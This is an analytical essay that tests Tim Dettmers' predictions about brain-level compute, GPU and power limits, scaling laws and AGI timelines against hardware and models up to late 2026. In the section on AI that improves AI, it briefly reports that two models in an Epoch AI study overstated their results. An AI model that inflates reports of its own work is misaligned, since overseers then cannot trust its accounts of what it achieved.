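CHIE-4, an AI computer owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, gives an idea of how much spending matters. It scores 3.76 petaflops on HPCG, and its listed core count implies about 4,100 Blackwell GPUs. If speed grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, 400,000 of them would score about 370 petaflops, 17 times as much as LineShine. That is an upper limit, because communication between GPUs would slow them down, but it suggests that an AI company could beat every supercomputer on Dettmers' chosen benchmark by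 buying enough chips. Even 370 petaflops is only about 1/2,900 of the speed he thought necessary.

The rest of the difference comes from precision and the kind of calculation. Neural networks mostly multiply dense matrices, as LINPACK does, and engineers have learned to overlap communication with computation. Llama 4 Behemoth's training used about a fifth of the GPUs' peak, while LineShine uses less than 1% of its peak on HPCG. Dettmers had said that HPCG would "dramatically" overestimate the speed of deep learning, but it turned out to underestimate it.

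Sustained speed at 16 or 8 bits also matches his brain estimate better, since he counted the operations of a convolutional network. His formula requires neither 64-bit numbers nor the sparse equations that HPCG solves.

### Transistors, networks and power

Dettmers expected quantum tunnelling, in which electrons leak through barriers that should stop them, to become an obstacle in 2016 or 2017, but it had already been one for years. In 2007 Intel changed the insulating material in its transistors, partly because electrons were tunnelling through the old one. Dettmers was right that chipmakers needed new materials, but they had begun using them before he wrote the essay.

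He also predicted that around 2025 transistors would consist of little more than a handful of atoms and progress might slow. Transistor gates are still dozens of atoms long, even in the chips that manufacturers began mass-producing in 2025 under the marketing label "2-nanometre". His warning about slower progress was more accurate. The memory cells on a chip have almost stopped shrinking, and Blackwell gets much of its advantage over the H100 by joining two large pieces of silicon in one package. It has about 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed but can draw 1,200 watts instead of 700, so the gain per watt is only about 50%.

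Dettmers' forecast for networks was partly right. In 2015 Mellanox had just reached 100 gigabits per second on a single link, and he expected no further milestone for quite a while, but Mellanox announced 200 the following year. CHIE-4 uses 400-gigabit links, and NVIDIA, which bought Mellanox, announced 800 in 2024. Link speeds therefore doubled three times in nine years, which matches the rate he gave.

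This slow growth hasn't held AI back as much as Dettmers feared, because designers found ways to depend less on those links. In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, 72 GPUs exchange data over much faster connections, and only traffic between racks has to use the ordinary network.

Memory bandwidth also grew, but it fell further behind arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's Titan X, a popular GPU for deep learning in 2015, could read 336 gigabytes per second, while a B200, another Blackwell GPU, can read 8,000. That is a 24-fold increase, but the B200's 16-bit arithmetic is about 340 times as fast as the Titan X's ordinary arithmetic. Dettmers correctly expected stacked memory chips to bring a further gain in bandwidth.

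Dettmers called power "the biggest hurdle of them all". Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, which cost about $23 million a year, and he doubted that anyone could justify a dedicated power plant for a supercomputer. By late 2026 Colossus 2 had an IT power capacity of 1,246 megawatts, 52 times what Tianhe-2 drew and more than the city of San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts. Microsoft was planning a 2,263-megawatt site for 2028.

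Dettmers was right that more speed would need much more electricity, but he underestimated how much companies would pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If power doubles every ten months and compute every seven, compute per watt doubles about every two years, so most of the recent growth has come from building larger sites. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a 24-megawatt computer would have a 16-bit peak of about 2.8×10^19 FLOP/s, which is 1/38 of Dettmers' estimate for the brain.

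### "Physically impossible with classical computers"

About five years after the essay, Dettmers, by then a PhD student, posted a more pessimistic forecast on LessWrong. He now thought AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". Engineers can't build structures smaller than atoms, a chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area, and signals can't travel faster than light. He added that printing smaller features produces more defects and that larger on-chip memories are slower. He expected chips to reach all these limits "within a couple of years".

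He argued that adding more chips would not solve the problem because communication would eventually take more time than the extra chips saved. He allowed for two more orders of magnitude of "capability", and another one or two from networks that are easier to spread across machines. He saw quantum computing as the only way past these limits, and thought it might overtake classical computers around 2035 if the overhead of correcting errors did not grow too fast.

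Dettmers didn't say how he measured capability, so his figure of two orders of magnitude is hard to test. Individual chips have stayed within it. The V100, NVIDIA's main AI chip until 2020, had a peak 16-bit speed of 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s, one-twentieth of a GB200's. But in 2020 Microsoft built OpenAI a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, and if they were V100s, Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times that cluster's peak speed. If he meant the compute available for training a model, most of the growth he allowed for has already happened, and the largest sites are still growing.

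Dettmers returned to the subject in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025. He doesn't use the 10^21 figure there and argues instead from the difficulty of moving data. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources, but data must still travel between memory and processor, and he says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. A larger memory is slower because some of its data is farther away. He says a company could easily build a chip with 10 exaflops (10^19 FLOP/s) of arithmetic, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

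Dettmers thinks GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers could add only once. He lists 16-bit precision, circuits for multiplying matrices, stacked memory, faster on-chip data transfer, 8-bit precision and 4-bit precision. But NVIDIA was already selling GPUs with the first three by the end of 2017, so they don't fit his date. The other three also raised performance per cost, so the 2018 peak holds only if we exclude them. His stronger point is that these features are running out, because going below 4 bits means giving up either speed or memory.

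Dettmers thinks better coordination within racks and data centres will stop producing large gains in 2026 or 2027. Steady improvement in AI needs exponentially more computation, and for years better GPUs offset the rising cost. Without further GPU improvements, the cost grows exponentially, so he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

### Fu's reply and the hardware of 2026

Dan Fu, who works on speeding up GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that leading training runs use only about 20% of the available FLOP/s, and that systems running finished models often use less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could recover some of the unused capacity. He also calls today's models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware and had not yet used clusters of more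 than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

Even perfect utilisation would speed up training only fivefold at a given precision. At their recent growth rate, the largest sites would achieve the same gain in about 16 months. Low utilisation also partly supports Dettmers, because his argument predicts that processors will wait for data. The disagreement is over how much of that waiting engineers can remove.

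Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* Dettmers again blamed the separation of memory from processor, known as the von Neumann bottleneck, and Fu again pointed to unused capacity. They agreed more about AI's value, which both thought would depend on how useful it was and how widely people adopted it.

Measurements of newer hardware partly support each of them. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* found that GB200 racks performed up to 55 times as well as H100s when producing 75 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each user. For the later GB300 racks, the figure was up to 65 times when both they and the H100s used 8-bit numbers. Faster arithmetic can't explain a gain that large, so most of it must come from connecting the GPUs better and dividing the work among them differently. These are the best cases, at speeds the older systems handle badly,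 but they show how much performance engineers could still gain without a much faster chip.

The move to 4 bits brought a smaller gain. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports 1.9 times the 8-bit speed in training and 3 times the peak speed in running models, with little loss of accuracy. The gain is still substantial and of the kind Fu expected, but it also uses up the last item on Dettmers' list.

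The build-out did not slow in the first year after Dettmers' warning. The largest site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025 and three times as many by the end of November 2026. Growth may reach a financial limit before a physical one. Nesov expects it to fall back to the slower pace of chip improvement once a single training system costs around $100 billion. Epoch AI expects the largest site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, the month after Dettmers' two years end.

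## What trained AI systems show

The largest data centres now peak near 10^21 FLOP/s, but Dettmers' forecast also assumes that a machine would need that much computing speed to reach human-level intelligence. In 2015 he had no generally capable system to compare with the brain. Today's models write software, interpret images and prove theorems, and we know roughly how much computation some of them use.

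### How performance depends on compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and researchers call its prediction error the loss. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls smoothly as compute C grows, roughly in proportion to C^-0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. Their results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

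Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted the loss L with this formula:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the weights a model learns), D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model is trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase N and D at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with about the same amount of compute.

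Developers have since found other ways to get more from their compute. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Nesov estimates that using one parameter in eight has about the same effect as tripling the training compute, and using one in 30 has about the same effect as multiplying it by six. These models also need more text per active parameter, and Nesov expects a shortage of new text from 2027. Commenters on the piece disagree about whether the best ratio of text to parameters stays constant as models grow.

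Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains. More compute in pretraining, the first stage of training, doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, but OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model at the time, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5.

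In a LessWrong post from about 2020, Dettmers wrote that intelligence is "all about compute capabilities". Scaling laws partly support his view, since steady improvement requires multiplying the compute. But they show no threshold at the brain's speed, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result.

In 2024, Dettmers himself achieved the kind of gain he had been reluctant to count on in 2015, by improving the software around a small model. The open model, with 8 billion parameters, at first solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs. It kept getting function names slightly wrong, so Dettmers added a search that matched each wrong name to a real one, and the model solved 7%. Making sure it closed its commands properly raised this to 14%, and further changes brought it to 24%, close to GPT-4o's 25%.

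### Running a model

A language model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful example because its developer published its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them per token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it produces 62 tokens per second, so one copy needs about 2 × 104 billion × 62, or 1.3×10^13 FLOP/s. Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)* lists the same total and active parameter counts for a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

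Dettmers' figure for the brain is 83 million times K3's rate. K3's rate is at the very bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The rule of two FLOP per parameter leaves out some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which can be considerable in long texts. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* shows that most of K3's layers use linear attention, which limits this work because the amount per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

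Counting only one user's share of a server's speed may give too low a figure, because the server answers many users at once and nobody could run K3 on a chip that did only 1.3×10^13 FLOP/s. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4-bit precision. Sixteen Blackwell GPUs have about twice that much memory, so we can count their combined peak speed instead.

The leading American companies rarely publish the sizes of their models. Nesov guesses that the largest model of 2026 has 1.3 trillion active parameters and treats 60 tokens per second as a realistic speed for such models. The table uses these figures for a large private model, and all of its values are rough calculations.

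| What is running | FLOP/s | Dettmers' figure is higher by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 1.3×10^13 | 83 million |
| One copy of a large private model | 1.6×10^14 | 7 million |
| Sixteen Blackwell GPUs at their 16-bit peak | 4×10^16 | 27,000 |
| 10,000 copies of a large private model | 1.6×10^18 | 700 |

The last row matters because AI systems can work in large teams. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If each agent ran like the large private model in the table, they used about 5×10^23 FLOP in total to produce their output. A brain as fast as Dettmers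 estimated would perform that many operations in eight minutes. The agents also had to read, which could multiply the total, but such a brain would perform even ten times as many operations in little more than an hour.

Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson says the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

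Mathematics of this quality evidently doesn't require 10^21 FLOP/s per mathematician. Dettmers could reply that mathematics is a niche, and that his premise was about a machine that can do most of what people do. He had told Scott LeGrand that specialised programs would match people with far less compute.

### Training a model

At 10^21 FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 10^30 operations in roughly 30 years (10^9 seconds). Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A person's first 30 years would take about 2,000 times as much computation.

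Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 1.3×10^27 FLOP to train, about 1/800 of Dettmers' total. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI* reaches the same number by assuming that a company trained on 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak. At the 20% that Meta reported for Llama 4, the result would be half as large. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of an earlier Mythos model, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, so Nesov's number is only an informed guess.

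The true gap is probably larger, because Dettmers' formula leaves out learning. In a neural network, calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. If the brain learned in a similar way, 30 years would take about 3×10^30 FLOP.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run would pass 10^30 FLOP in 2030. Nesov expects slower growth, to 2.2×10^29 FLOP in 2031.

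The comparison leaves out how much less language the brain learns from, a difference that favours Dettmers. With 1.3 trillion active parameters and 1.3×10^27 FLOP, a model would train on about 170 trillion tokens. Someone who heard or read three words a second for every waking hour of 30 years would encounter about 2 billion words. The brain's extra computation may be what allows it to learn from so much less. Trained models therefore show that a different route to many human abilities takes less compute, but not how much the brain itself uses.

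### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's speed to forecast transformative AI (TAI) in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Transformative AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, in line with Carlsmith, and assumed that a comparable machine would need about ten times as much.

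Cotra then estimated the training compute in six ways. One multiplied the brain's speed by the time a person takes to grow up, and allowed for machines learning less efficiently. Three began with a neural network roughly as fast as the brain and used scaling laws to estimate how many examples it would need. These three differed in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years. Another based the number of parameters on the size of the human genome, and the last added up the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution.

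She weighted the six results and projected how prices, budgets and algorithms would change. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040. If Dettmers' figure replaced hers, the method based on growing up would require about a million times as much compute. The three neural-network methods would require a far larger increase, because a larger network also needs more training examples.

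We can't yet judge the accuracy of Cotra's forecast date, but one of her assumptions was too cautious. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two or three years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that it had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued from 2020 to 2026, a training run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP would achieve as much as one of 7×10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. Cotra put most of her probability on requirements above 10^30 FLOP. Her requirements may still prove right, since AI hasn't yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, but AI systems have already done important intellectual work with less compute.

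### The abilities Dettmers doubted

Dettmers wrote that human-level computer vision was "far away indeed". As an example, he said he could look out of his window and tell how much water and sunlight a plant needed without knowing its name, and he thought deep learning would not manage this for quite some time. Models that take both images and text now answer such questions from a photograph. Dettmers also told a reader that no algorithm could see whether a situation was funny. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes GPT-4's explanation of why a picture of a phone with an old monitor plug is a joke.

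His other examples are harder to judge because they depend on knowing particular people and reacting to them in the moment, which tests with photographs barely measure. One was recognising a friend who waves from 300 metres away. Another was Genie, a severely neglected girl who hardly learned to speak but communicated with strangers remarkably well through looks and gestures.

Dettmers said the only way to combine two separate systems, such as one for vision and one for language, was to design a model for a specific task. In 2022, DeepMind built Flamingo by training new layers to connect a trained vision model to a trained language model, leaving the weights of both unchanged. Flamingo could take on new visual tasks after seeing a few examples.

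He also wrote that translating poetry, recipes and cultural texts was "far beyond the reach" of the algorithms of the time. Models now translate recipes routinely. For literary prose, Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) found that professional translators preferred GPT-3.5's output when it translated whole paragraphs rather than one sentence at a time, but still saw serious errors. Current models are much stronger and can now translate poetry, even in metre and rhyme, though whether they match the best human translators is partly a matter of taste.

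Dettmers' robotics example was a chess capture in which a robot arm had to lift one piece, pick up another with the same hand, and put both in their places, whatever the set, position and angle. He said the technology of the time could not do this. In 2011, Matuszek and colleagues had already described Gambit, a robot that played with arbitrary boards and pieces. But holding two pieces in one hand is harder, and nobody seems to have demonstrated it under all the conditions he set, so this claim has held up better than his others.

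Dettmers expected that by 2035 AI would "dominate the world" but have no significant intelligence, and would give "narrow responses for narrow contexts". In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He was using them for grant proposals, blog posts and reviews, and partly credited them with making his first year as a professor feel easy. He had also built an agent system for his email, but when he timed himself, he found that he was faster with ordinary Gmail.

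### What counts as AGI

Dettmers gave one reader a forecast of a century or more, and he made a second forecast in his LessWrong post. There, his probability for AGI peaked in 2035 to 2037 if quantum computers worked, and otherwise he predicted no AGI at all. On a friend's advice, he moved the remaining probability to after 2100. Whether AI is close to AGI in late 2026 depends largely on which of his definitions we use.

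In 2020 Dettmers required an AGI system to answer like a competent human and make no "silly" mistakes. Current systems fail that test. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Competent mathematicians also make sign errors, so the standard is hard to apply. Dettmers said that if AGI only had to solve problems better than humans on average, he would roughly agree with another forecaster's earlier dates. That weaker standard may already be achievable for problems that a computer can present and check.

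In December 2025, Dettmers added that AGI must do economically useful physical work. Artificial Analysis tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a general language model but far too unreliable for most jobs. Systems built for robots do better on narrower work. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96% success, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026).

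Dettmers thinks robots will improve slowly because they need expensive data from the physical world. He also argues that most of the unsolved tasks aren't worth automating, because factories already have specialised machines and he would rather fold his own laundry. These two arguments are in tension. If the remaining physical tasks have little economic value, a machine that can't do them could still transform the economy. If they have great value, as nursing and construction do, companies have good reason to pay for the data.

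### AI that improves AI

A singularity requires AI that can improve itself, so human-level AI would not be enough on its own. A system that can't fold a shirt might still speed up AI research, so failing Dettmers' physical test doesn't rule out a singularity.

The evidence on whether AI can do AI research is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

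Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures the share of work that AI leads rather than the pace of progress, which could increase by much less if the remaining human work holds everything else back.

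In 2025, Dettmers argued against runaway self-improvement on the grounds that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, however clever the researcher. He expects superintelligence to fill gaps in what AI can do but not to extend the frontier. Returns do diminish, but AI also adds to the resources available for research. If each improvement yields enough extra research to produce the next, progress can accelerate even as problems get harder. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and chip shortages or slow experiments could prevent it.

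In the comments under his 2015 essay, Dettmers described a much lower bar for being close to a singularity. A reader called Paul argued that a singularity could come gradually, from many specialised systems that help people build better ones. Dettmers agreed that it would be gradual, and said we would be on the verge of it when AIs that were good at some things but "generally sub-human" became cheap enough for many people, or at least large companies, to run in large numbers. He expected that to take considerable time. Companies now run thousands of such systems, and Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. By that description, we are already on the verge of a singularity, although Dettmers later told another reader that the whole concept was "nonsense".
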